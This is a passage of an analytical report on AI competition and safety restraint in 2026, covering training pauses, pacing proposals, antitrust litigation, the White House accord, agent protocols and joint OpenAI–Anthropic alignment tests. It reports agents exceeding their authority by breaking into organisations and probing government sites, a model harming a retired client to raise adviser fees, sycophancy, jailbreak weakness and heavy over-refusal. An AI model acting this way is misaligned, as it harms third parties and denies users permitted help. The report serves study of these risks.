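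A wider pause came in September, when OpenAI stopped training its latest models. The Associated Press (2026) reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* that OpenAI would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards, and the pause had no end date. On 28 September news broke that OpenAI was also shelving the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Reuters (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that internal tests had found the model did not reliably stay within the limits of its authority.

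After reviewing 141,000 test runs, Anthropic disclosed in July that Claude had broken into three organisations, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* (2026). Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it responded by halting cybersecurity tests run by outside parties and pausing its riskier training environments for several weeks.

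Pauses of this kind are limited evidence against the claim that competition prevents restraint. A developer whose agents break into other companies risks lawsuits, investigations and lost customers, so it may have commercial reasons to stop even while its rivals continue. Customers are also unlikely to want an agent that exceeds its instructions. A team in the race model would take similar precautions for its own benefit.

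Anthropic's announcement of 30 November is a stronger counterexample. Amodei said the company had postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and protect it against theft. He said no incident had prompted the decision. Mathur (2026) reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic was also moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work. The company postponed the general release of some advanced models and limited its internal use of one, according to Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work* (2026).

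Amodei called six weeks a substantial delay because the leading American developers are usually within a few months of each other, and their lead over Chinese developers is rarely more than six to 12 months. If Anthropic were three months ahead of its nearest rival, a six-week delay would use up almost half of that lead.

Outsiders can't easily check this. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* (2026), a post on a personal blog, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date and that Anthropic alone decides when its safeguards are good enough. The post also gives a reason to believe something did change. Anthropic had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in its IPO prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk.

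Postponing the model did Anthropic little visible harm. The company released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, so it still had new products to sell. Its shares rose by 15.9% on the day of the announcement, though some funds had to buy them that day because the company was joining a stock index. Any technical setback would appear only later, when Anthropic would otherwise have finished the postponed model.

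An earlier delay may have set Anthropic back further. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote in October that the company had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". The estimate is his own, and he has an interest in showing that Anthropic makes sacrifices for safety.

There is little evidence that rivals exploited any of these gaps. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, as Freedom Bunker reports, while OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra and Anthropic postponed its training run. Their restraint didn't lead Google to stop releasing models, but Google must have begun work on these four much earlier, so the timing doesn't show that it sped up because the others had slowed down.

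Anthropic also began an experiment in which it waits 14 days before using a newly trained frontier model to help develop more capable ones. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) tests such a rule in a forecasting model of AI progress. A 14-day wait delayed superintelligence by only 37 days, because researchers could keep using the previous model, which was only slightly worse. If that is roughly right, the rule places little burden on Anthropic but also gives society little extra time.

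The pauses with known lengths lasted between two weeks and about four months. That fits both the race model, in which a leader can take more precautions when its lead is longer, and Anthropic's promise to delay only while it has a lead. Competition may therefore limit how long a developer will pause more than whether it pauses. OpenAI's open-ended pause in September would be evidence against this idea if OpenAI kept the pause in place after losing its lead.

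### Has rivalry shortened safety testing?

The most direct evidence comes from eight people familiar with OpenAI's model testing, whom the Financial Times (2025) cited in *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time*. They said staff and outside groups had recently had only days to evaluate new models, compared with several months in the past. They blamed pressure to release models quickly and stay ahead of competitors. OpenAI said it had made testing more efficient, partly through automation.

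Both explanations could be true. Automated tests can cover in a day what once took people weeks, but testers still need time to discover unexpected dangers. The sources were anonymous, and the report doesn't show how long OpenAI would have tested the same models without rivals. Still, the report is better evidence than the general warnings about a race, because it describes a specific change and comes from people who saw it.

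Deadlines set by safety rules can also cause rushed testing. Anthropic's first policy required new tests every three months, and in October 2024 the company extended the interval to six. It explained that the shorter interval had forced its teams to favour frequent tests over thorough ones. Its latest round had finished three days late, and some of the tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities.

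Developers could provide better evidence by publishing, for every major model, the date testers first got access, the release date and any tests left unfinished. Researchers could then check whether testing gets shorter when a rival is about to launch a model, after allowing for automation and for how much each new model differs from the last.

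## The 2026 proposals to slow frontier development together

A company that pauses alone can lose its lead, but it would keep its position if its rivals paused for as long. Between July and November 2026, people at the leading American AI companies proposed several ways to pace development jointly. By early December the companies had agreed with the White House on audits and internal controls but had announced no common limit on the pace of development.

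### The July letter and the September essay

On 28 July, more than a thousand employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". According to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* (2026), the signatories included chief executives and chief scientists. They asked the US government to back international work on ways to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", in which AI does much of the research that produces its successors. Within a day the letter had 1,224 signatories, and both OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed it, Mowshowitz reported in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*.

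*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) explains that the signatories wanted the means to slow down if that ever became necessary. They didn't ask any company to slow down yet, so signing didn't put their employers at a disadvantage in the race.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that summer that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society could prepare. The headline may be wrong about the game, because a company that would slow down if its rivals did is in a stag hunt. But executives in a prisoner's dilemma would also want rivals to believe they were willing to slow down, so public statements can't show which game the companies are in.

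Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further on 12 September in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) gives two reasons for his change of mind: AI progress had sped up since the middle of the year, partly because AI was helping to build new AI, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July. Amodei estimated that within six to 12 months, more capable agents with the same faults could take over the whole internet. He believed an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the danger.

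AP's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Industry Needs to Slow Down* (2026) quotes Joe Benton, a former Anthropic employee who worked on a safety team. He wrote that many safety researchers feel their companies are "trapped in a race", because if they stop, less conscientious people will take their place.

Amodei's essay proposed three steps. First, companies would admit outside evaluators. Second, they would coordinate with one another and with democratic governments on standards and the pace of development. Third, the United States would seek agreements with authoritarian governments, including China's. Anthropic immediately committed to admitting evaluators, but under Amodei's plan an industry-wide slowdown depended on other parties.

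*4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) reports that three rivals, Altman, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, endorsed variations of the proposal within hours. Altman said OpenAI would admit evaluators too. AP's *The problem with slowing down AI* (2026) quotes him as saying that pacing has significant costs and that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness". He added that AI progress would remain rapid. These statements did not include an agreement on how much any company would slow down.

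### Evaluators and common limits

Embedded evaluators address the problem that no company can see how fast its rivals are moving. Under Amodei's plan, independent teams from organisations such as METR would have desks, access badges and company laptops. They could talk to employees, see roughly what the company's own risk teams see, and publish their conclusions without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic could remove sensitive information from a report, but not findings just because they were unflattering. Amodei compared the evaluators to banking supervisors who work inside the banks they oversee.

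In a stag hunt, evaluators could assure companies that their rivals are cooperating, but only if evaluators worked at every important competitor. A company that is the only one to admit evaluators reassures its rivals but learns nothing about them. Infobae adds that letting outsiders check what a company does isn't the same as slowing down. Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, told AP that until companies make their commitments firm and public, such auditing remains "voluntarily-provided, company-controlled".

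Shared limits are meant to remove the advantage of moving faster than everyone else. Amodei hoped that leading companies could agree on safety standards and on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress". To agree on such limits, they would need a way to measure progress.

In November, OpenAI proposed using improvements in perplexity to set the pace of frontier development, Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196*. The company published figures for how its own models' perplexity had improved and asked other companies to do the same. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next piece of a text, so a lower figure is better. A model with a perplexity of 10 is as unsure as if it had to choose between ten equally likely options. Developers could, for instance, agree not to reduce perplexity by more than a tenth in six months.

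Such a limit would be hard to design well. Two companies can compare perplexity only if they test their models on the same text and divide it into pieces the same way. The figures also describe pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text. A company could stay within the limit and still make its model much more capable through later training. To prevent this, the agreement would have to cover other measures, and each one would reveal more about the company's work to its competitors.

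### When slowing down looks like a cartel

Competitors that share such information and agree on a limit may be breaking the law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. An agreement to restrict output is a classic example. If oil companies agree to pump less, petrol becomes scarcer and its price rises.

AI companies that agree to slow down would be holding back improvements. Suppose two of them each charge $20 a month and release a better model every three months, because customers would otherwise switch to the rival. If they agree to release one every six months, subscribers pay the same $20 for an older model. Neither company loses customers, and both save money on training. Companies could sign the same agreement because they feared a disaster or because they simply wanted to spend less.

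Good motives may not be a defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a professional body defended its ban on members competing on price by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court held that defendants can't justify a restraint by arguing that competition itself is harmful. This is awkward for pacing, because its supporters argue that competition makes companies careless.

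Agreements on technical standards usually carry less risk, because they can benefit customers and the companies still compete. Anthropic has worked with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a shared scale for the severity of jailbreaks, which are ways of getting around a model's safeguards (Digital Trends, *Anthropic wants everyone to take a chill pill*, 2026). Such a scale doesn't limit how quickly the companies can improve their models.

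AI companies were worried about antitrust law well before Amodei's essay. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) describes fears inside these companies that working with competitors would attract regulators, and quotes a request from Anthropic for official guidance on what companies may do together. In June 2026, after Anthropic had raised the possibility of a coordinated and verified pause, Felstead warned in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that antitrust law might prevent one.

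### Buist v. Anthropic

On 18 September, six days after the essay, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company, in a federal court in California. They allege that the four companies agreed to slow the improvement of competing products. They want to represent other customers as well, and they seek an injunction and triple damages. According to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* (2026), they claim that a slowdown would harm them by reducing the value of paid AI subscriptions.

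*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) explains that the plaintiffs rely on executives' public statements and press reports, and have no leaked emails or secret witnesses. They don't accuse the companies of inventing their safety concerns. In their account, the agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public", with Amodei's essay as the offer and his rivals' replies as the acceptance.

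Amodei had written that companies would need a narrow antitrust waiver for certain conversations about safety. Two days later Altman said OpenAI didn't intend to wait for an exemption or legislation. The next day OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs argue that the request for a waiver shows the companies knew the legal risk, and that going ahead without one shows intent.

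These events are better evidence of cooperation than of an agreement to slow down. Companies can discuss safety without promising to delay anything, and the law allows each to reach the same decision independently. Altman's clearest promise was to admit evaluators, which doesn't limit the pace of development. Google's run of Gemini 4 releases that autumn also makes a working pact look unlikely. The plaintiffs' case would be much stronger if they found evidence that the companies had agreed on a limit or planned delays together.

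No ruling had become public by early December. But a lawsuit can discourage cooperation even if it fails, because companies have to pay lawyers, hand over documents and risk large damages. If a court decided that ten million subscribers had each lost $10 in value, triple damages would come to $300 million.

### Ways to cooperate legally

The waiver Amodei requested would permit specific conversations about safety, with the government as a mediator. Its opponents object to companies writing their own limits. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, told AP that a small group of companies with similar commercial interests shouldn't set the rules "behind an antitrust waiver". A waiver would be easier to defend if it covered only safety matters, required the companies to publish what they agreed and excluded discussion of prices or customers.

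US law already contains partial solutions. Companies can describe a planned arrangement to the Justice Department and ask whether it would sue. A favourable answer would give them some reassurance, but customers could still sue, as the *Buist* plaintiffs did. Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, companies that notify the government of a joint research project would pay only actual damages if they lost a lawsuit, instead of three times as much. Congress could offer similar protection for joint work on safety.

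Companies can also avoid making an agreement with each other by each giving its data to an independent evaluator, which would publish a general assessment without passing on one company's plans to another. Or the government could impose the limit, so that each company would just be obeying the law. American companies may lobby jointly for such a law, since the courts protect petitions to the government even from competitors. Antitrust law is therefore a much greater obstacle to a private pact to slow down than to a joint request for regulation.

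### The White House accord

President Trump chose a voluntary accord, which he and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed on 29 September. It is based on independent audits and stronger internal controls. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball, 2026) describes it as a continuation of self-regulation. Amodei has since said that the accord calls for steps similar to his plan for embedded evaluators.

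The accord originally had no dates. On 3 December officials met the companies and set some, which Reuters lists in *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026):

| Date | What the companies undertook to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of their models |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for introducing controls that monitor alignment, so that models don't enter digital or technical systems in unexpected ways |
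| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for these controls |
| 31 January 2027 | "Aim to have" an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

The accord sets no penalty for a company that misses a date, as Faisal (2026) notes in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*. The company might face embarrassment and questions from customers or investors. It would run more legal risk by falsely claiming to have hired an auditor, because false statements to investors or customers can be illegal.

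The deadlines make some failures easier to notice, since outsiders can find out whether a company has named an auditor. They will find it much harder to judge whether the auditor sees enough or whether the controls work. Each company also chooses its own auditor, and the standards due in January are internal. Six companies could therefore meet every deadline and still provide very different levels of protection.

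These rivals signed the accord despite competing with each other, but it requires little that would slow them down. It involves what Askell, Brundage and Hadfield call low exposure, because a company that hires an auditor loses little even if its rivals do not hire one. The accord is much weaker evidence about whether the same companies would accept a rule that delayed a valuable model.

### The November proposals

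On 30 November Amodei published a second essay outlining a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing of frontier development. In September he had argued that regulation was the most effective way to pace development because it "covers even those who are unwilling to cooperate voluntarily" (quoted in *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, The American Conservative, 2026).

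The speed limit would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to help build the next one, and an agency could extend the wait. Freedom Bunker reports that Amodei compares it to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor. If each new model halved the time needed to build its successor, the gaps between models would shrink from 120 days to 60, 30 and 15, leaving people less and less time to study each one. If only the newest model could do the research, a 60-day wait would keep every gap above 60 days.

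Researchers can keep using the previous model while they wait, so Gould and Bostock estimate that a 60-day rule would delay superintelligence by only 126 days. The delay could still be useful if evaluators spent it finding faults in the new model, but it would be much shorter than the year or two that Amodei hoped for in September.

The wait needs to apply to every leading company because a company that waits alone loses some or all of its lead. Suppose waiting sets a company back 20 days and company A is 15 days ahead of company B. If A waits alone, it ends up five days behind. If both wait, A stays 15 days ahead, and neither has a competitive reason to object.

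Amodei also wants the government to have the legal power to stop dangerous models. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test for dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. According to Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile opinion piece that summarises the plan in detail, officials could block training and internal use as well as commercial release, but only through a defined administrative process. Companies would also have to assess risks before training a new frontier model or using it internally.

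A legal power to block only releases would leave a large gap. Once AI speeds up AI research, a company may gain more from using its best model internally than from selling it. If the law stopped company A from releasing a dangerous model, A could still use it to build a better one and pull further ahead of company B. B would then have a reason to do the same with its own untested models, and the race would continue out of public view.

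The last element, pacing, would require companies to reach set levels of safety before advancing their models further, as Common Dreams explains in *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). In the 2016 race model, this would amount to a legal minimum for the safety level *s*. Neither team could then win by dropping below it, so the leader would no longer have to cut its precautions to stay in front.

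All of this depends on tests that can distinguish a safe model from a dangerous one. Mowshowitz supports the principles but points out that the major developers already test their models before release. He also suspects that, however well a risk report is specified, a reluctant company could meet the requirements without taking them seriously. An agency that used a weak test would approve dangerous models and let their developers cite the approval if anything went wrong. Amodei tries to limit that danger by insisting that companies remain liable for harm caused by a lack of reasonable care, even if they complied with the law.

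### Regulatory capture and the frozen lead

David Sacks, an investor who has advised Trump on AI, accuses Amodei of wanting "a DMV for AI", according to Fortune (2026). The DMV (Department of Motor Vehicles) is the American driver-licensing office, notorious for its queues. Sacks' deeper concern is regulatory capture, where an industry's leading companies gain influence over the regulator and use its rules to keep competitors out.

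This can happen even if nobody intends it. Suppose a safety law costs every developer $20 million a year. That is 0.1% of revenue for a company with $20 billion in sales, but 10% for one with $200 million. A three-month wait for approval could also bankrupt a start-up with six months of cash left. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* (2026), which appeared before the September essay, argues that only rich companies could afford independent testing. It also argues that Amodei's approach would suppress open models, which anyone can download and run and which compete with Anthropic's products.

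The choice of evaluators also raises suspicion. METR says it takes no money from AI companies, but The American Conservative reports that it has received funding from Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy's co-founder, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Amodei's sister Daniela. The magazine adds that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. These connections are a good reason for a public body to choose and pay the evaluators, perhaps with a levy on the companies, though they don't show that anyone has softened a finding.

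Amodei answers that the effect of regulation depends on what it contains. He told critics that Anthropic tries "very hard" to propose rules that slow down frontier companies and help smaller ones. In his post, archived by The Code, he cites a California law that exempts companies below a $500 million threshold, and says Anthropic favours stricter tests for the most advanced models than for others. Fortune adds that many industries thrive despite safety regulation.

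The exemptions largely answer the worry about small start-ups. They do less for a well-funded company trying to catch up with the leaders, because it would have to meet the full requirements just as it became a serious competitor. They also don't address start-up founder Brivael Le Pogam's objection that the leading companies would write the rules. He complains that Amodei talks a lot about controlling AI without saying anything about controlling the officials who could shut it down.

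Some critics who welcome regulation distrust the AI executives calling for a slowdown. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom. But he points out that when Amodei called for a slowdown, Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public. He doesn't think the industry should police itself.

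Rivals might suspect the leader of wanting to freeze its lead. In the earlier example, if A and B both wait, A stays 15 days ahead for as long as the rule lasts. A law could avoid this by applying only to new models that advance the frontier, as Anthropic's voluntary 14-day rule does. The leader would then have to wait after each new model, while a follower still catching up would not.

But this design would also narrow the gap between the companies, which could be dangerous, based on the 2016 race model. A law that helps trailing companies therefore needs a firm minimum safety standard, or it could make the companies less careful about everything it doesn't regulate.

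Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, questioned whether the whole industry needed to slow down, and pointed to Meta's own decision to hold back a model (ETV Bharat, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, 2026). His argument is reasonable if each company can recognise a dangerous model and would suffer most of the harm from releasing it. It is weaker for a disaster that would mostly harm other people, or for a danger that takes longer to fix than the company's lead will last. Amodei replies to companies that want to be left to act responsibly that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

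Other critics think the plan is too weak. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a permanent ban on superintelligent AI. Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thinks an authoritarian state might build powerful AI first, so national rivalry limits even his own proposal.

### Competition, law and politics

Anthropic promised to admit embedded evaluators before any rival had agreed to. Competition limited how much the evaluators could see, but it didn't stop the practice from spreading.

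The effect is stronger for the waiting period. Anthropic makes itself wait 14 days but wants the law to require everyone to wait 60 to 90, at least four times as long. Fear of falling behind would explain the gap, though Anthropic may have other reasons for starting with 14 days. Tech Trenches notes that Amodei calls the rule an experiment, and a company may want to learn from a short trial before attempting a longer one.

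It is harder to say why the companies didn't agree on common limits. Antitrust law was a concern, but it didn't stop OpenAI from talking to two competitors, and OpenAI said it would not wait for an exemption. The law may still have kept the companies from agreeing on a specific limit. Another possible reason is that each wanted a limit that suited its own position. If Congress granted a narrow waiver and the companies still couldn't settle on a limit, competition would be the more likely explanation.

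Politics has been the main obstacle to a law. Most of the leading companies supported some form of pacing in September, but Trump rejected the idea. Alberto (2026), in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, quotes him saying "whoever wins AI wins" and notes that China rejected it too. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, writes that Republicans in Congress had done little to regulate AI.

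Trump's stated reason is competition, since he fears losing to China. That may be why he refused, but his administration has also long preferred light regulation, which it expects to encourage innovation. Amodei and Mowshowitz both argue that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. If Trump accepted their estimate of the lead and still opposed a law, his dislike of regulation would be the better explanation.

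Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, and their leaders have joined calls for a bill. Trump could veto it, and Congress would then need a two-thirds majority in each house to make it law.

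## Standards that competing companies did build together

Competing companies have built some shared standards without an antitrust waiver or an act of Congress. Since 2024 the largest AI developers have adopted common protocols, or rules for exchanging messages, that let their agents use other companies' software and pass work to each other. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models for dangerous behaviour, and six developers agreed to warn one another about threats.

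### From company projects to common property

Anthropic created the Model Context Protocol (MCP) to solve a problem for its own teams. MCP connects an AI system to tools and data, such as a calendar or a company's stock records. Google designed Agent2Agent (A2A) to let one agent hand work to another. The Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that manages software shared by competing companies, now hosts both.

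| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 2024 | Anthropic publishes MCP for anyone to use |
| April 2025 | Google publishes A2A |
| June 2025 | Google gives A2A to the Linux Foundation |
| August 2025 | IBM merges its own agent protocol into A2A |
| December 2025 | Anthropic gives MCP to the new Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation |
| March 2026 | A2A's first stable version appears |
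| August 2026 | A2A moves to the Agentic AI Foundation |

Amazon, Cisco, Microsoft, Salesforce, SAP and ServiceNow joined Google in founding the A2A project (Surapaneni, Segal and Vakoc, *Google Cloud donates A2A to Linux Foundation*, 2025). Anthropic, OpenAI and the payments company Block contributed the Agentic AI Foundation's first projects, and Google, Microsoft and Amazon were among its founding members. Top-tier membership cost $350,000, according to Willison's *Agentic AI Foundation* (2025). The foundation named 49 members in its launch announcement (Agentic AI Foundation, 2025) and had more than 250 by August 2026 (Axios, *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home*, 2026).

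OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot all support MCP, although a competitor invented it. The project's blog, Model Context Protocol (2026), reported in July that its main software kits were getting almost half a billion downloads a month. There are fewer users than that, because automated systems often download the same software repeatedly. The Linux Foundation reports that more than 150 organisations support A2A, and that Microsoft and Amazon have built it into their cloud services (*A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms*, 2026).

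Anthropic also gave up sole control of MCP. Nick Cooper of OpenAI is one of the core maintainers, who help decide which changes go into the protocol. In November 2026 the maintainers moved to two releases a year, and the next is due on 30 March 2027.

### One request between two agents

Suppose that one of the bakery chains from the earlier example needs 20 tonnes of flour. Its purchasing agent contacts a mill's sales agent that it has never dealt with. Under A2A, as Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, describes the protocol, the exchange could go like this:

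1. The bakery's agent fetches the mill's *agent card*, a public file at a fixed address on the mill's website. The card identifies the agent and its provider, lists its skills, and explains how to connect to it and log in.
2. The bakery's agent chooses the first connection method on the card that it can use. It then sends a message asking for a price for 20 tonnes of bread flour, delivered by 1 March.
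3. The mill's agent opens a *task* with its own number and marks it "submitted", then "working". It checks the mill's stock, perhaps through MCP, by naming a search tool and supplying the search terms. The bakery's agent sees none of this.
4. The mill's agent needs a delivery address, so it changes the task to "input required". The bakery's agent sends the address with the task number.
5. The mill's agent returns the result, which A2A calls an *artifact*. Here it is a price quotation. It then marks the task "completed".

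The mill's agent could also have rejected the task or reported it as failed. Because every company uses the same labels, the bakery's programmers don't have to write new software for each mill. If the bakery accepts the price, a companion protocol can authorise the payment.

### What the protocol doesn't settle

The designers of the Agent2Agent (A2A) protocol treat the other agent as a black box, so a bakery's agent can't inspect the model, memory or plans of a mill's agent. This protects trade secrets, which makes the protocol acceptable to competitors, but it also means that neither side can look inside the other's agent to check whether it is honest.

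If the mill's agent claims that only 20 tonnes are left and that another buyer is interested, even though the warehouse is full, its message still follows every rule of A2A. Since March 2026 an agent card can carry a cryptographic signature, which helps the bakery confirm that the card came from the mill, but not that the agent's claims are true.

The card also doesn't show whose interests an agent puts first. An agent that offers to find the cheapest flour might earn a commission from one of the mills. The card fields that Ghumare describes include the agent's provider but not who pays the agent.

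A2A also does not resolve conflicts of interest. If the flour arrives mouldy, the task still counts as completed, and the two companies have to rely on their contract or go to court. The bakery chains' panic orders after a poor harvest would also be valid messages. A common protocol could make it easier for rival mills' agents to agree on a price.

These protocols therefore mainly address miscoordination, which Hammond and colleagues expected to shrink anyway as AI improved. They also include some protections. For example, MCP's July version makes it easier for a tool to pause for the user's confirmation before an action such as deleting data. But customers want such protections, so the companies had a commercial reason to include them.

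### Why competitors agreed

Without a common protocol, ten companies that make agents and 200 that make tools would need 2,000 separate connections to link every agent to every tool. A common protocol reduces this to 210 adaptations, because each company adapts its own product once. An agent that can't work with other companies' agents is also harder to sell. Rao Surapaneni of Google Cloud told Axios that the company expected customers to use agents from several providers, which would have to work together.

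A company that abandons the protocol also harms itself, so, as in any coordination game, no inspector is needed to enforce it. Suppose that five companies each supply a fifth of all agents. If one leaves, its agents can no longer connect to the other 80%, and its customers notice the first time a connection fails.

The calculation changes if one company supplies 80% of the agents. By leaving the shared protocol, it would lose contact with only 20% of the market, while its competitors would lose contact with 80%. It might keep a private protocol and wait for its competitors' customers to switch. Even a smaller company risks losing customers by supporting an open protocol, because they can then change provider more easily. So competition may have helped produce this standard, because the agreement probably depended on several strong competitors, none of which could impose its own format.

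The A2A protocol has shared ownership, and its supporters include direct competitors. The Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026) argues that they would not keep cooperating if one participant controlled the protocol. Google gave up that control but gained a much wider market for agents that use A2A.

Safety standards usually lack these advantages. A developer that skips its safety tests can still connect its agents to everyone else's, and customers may never find out.

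Developers could make some safety rules work more like a protocol by having their agents refuse to deal with any agent that lacks a certificate from an independent tester. A company that skipped the tests would then lose access to the market. This would work only for things that software can check quickly, such as whether somebody has tested an agent, and not for whether the agent is telling the truth in a particular deal.

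### Whether the protocols are splitting along national lines

Chinese companies' adoption of A2A counts against a simple split along national lines. Huawei, which is subject to US trade restrictions, uses A2A to connect the assistant on its phones with other companies' apps. Tencent's WeChat uses it to let assistants from Huawei and other phone makers send messages and start calls. In Europe, Germany's SAP helped found the A2A project, and Sweden's Ericsson and the Dutch payments company Adyen were early members of the Agentic AI Foundation.

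National rivalry therefore hasn't stopped some major Chinese and European companies from supporting protocols that began in the United States. A later split is still possible, because a company can support A2A abroad and a different protocol at home. Two countries could also use the same message format and still disagree about which agents to trust or where to store their data.

The US government is trying to shape these standards while letting industry lead. On 17 February 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, launched the AI Agent Standards Initiative. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* lists three tasks: supporting industry standards and American leadership in international standards bodies, encouraging open protocols, and advancing research on the security and identity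 of agents. The agency asked for comments on agent security by 9 March and on identity by 2 April, and planned listening sessions from April. It promised guidelines "in the months ahead" but set no dates.

The law firm Pillsbury (2026) expects that such standards may later influence government purchasing and bank supervision. Companies would then have a stronger reason to follow them, even without a new law.

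NIST also says it wants to cement "U.S. dominance at the technological frontier", so national rivalry is one reason for creating the standard. The same aim could make other governments reluctant to adopt it, particularly if it covers identity or security, where they might fear giving American companies too much control.

### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

Common protocols bring in customers, but it is less clear how a company gains by letting a competitor look for faults in its products. Even so, in June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models, and they published the results on 27 August. Both companies switched off some of the safety filters around their models to allow the tests.

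Anthropic tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini alongside its own Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava et al., 2025) describes how a version of Claude played users and invented difficult situations over long conversations. Another copy of Claude then scored the tested models' behaviour, usually without being told which model it was judging.

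None of the models was severely misaligned. OpenAI's o3 did as well as Anthropic's models or better, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more likely to help with harmful requests, including requests for advice on making drugs and bombs. All the models except o3 showed some sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user.

In one simulated conversation, GPT-4.1 served its principal faithfully but treated a third party badly. A financial adviser asked it to plan investments for a 68-year-old retired widow who was worried about volatility. The model recommended putting 55% of her money into shares and similar investments, including cryptocurrency and funds that use borrowing to triple their exposure. It calculated that the adviser's annual fees would rise from about 1% to roughly 3%.

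OpenAI (2025) found that the Claude models were good at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them, but were more vulnerable than o3 and o4-mini to some attempts to get around their safeguards. On tests of factual accuracy, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the time, which avoided many errors but made them less useful. The o3 and o4-mini models answered more often and made more things up.

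Neither set of tests gives a fair ranking. A Claude judge might give higher scores to answers that resemble Claude's, although o3's high scores suggest that any such bias was limited. OpenAI's testers wrote some of their attacks to exploit weaknesses in OpenAI's own models and then reused them against Claude, which probably made Claude look stronger. Both companies warned against exact comparisons.

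The exercise was also much more limited than the joint testing that Hammond and colleagues think may be necessary. The companies tested only models they had already released, and they didn't have their agents interact with each other. Anthropic couldn't use tests that required access to a model's private reasoning.

### Cooperation without obvious sales

The joint tests suggest that competitors sometimes cooperate for reasons other than winning customers. VentureBeat reports that the companies said the results would help businesses choose between models, so the tests may have had a small commercial benefit. But each company also gave its main competitor the chance to publish embarrassing findings about it.

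A better explanation for the tests is that the companies risked little by running them. They used models that were already public, so the tests didn't delay any releases and revealed few secrets. OpenAI launched GPT-5 before the results came out, and much of the criticism therefore applied to older products. Both companies also learned from the tests. Bowman and colleagues say that OpenAI's findings helped Anthropic understand the limitations of its own models, and that testing OpenAI's models improved Anthropic's methods.

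The deal was also easy to check. If Anthropic had published its findings and OpenAI had kept quiet, everyone would have noticed. A company's promise to run thorough internal tests is much harder to verify. So competitors may agree to a safety measure that earns them nothing, as long as it requires little of them and they can see whether the others are complying. The joint tests don't show whether they would accept one that delayed them by months.

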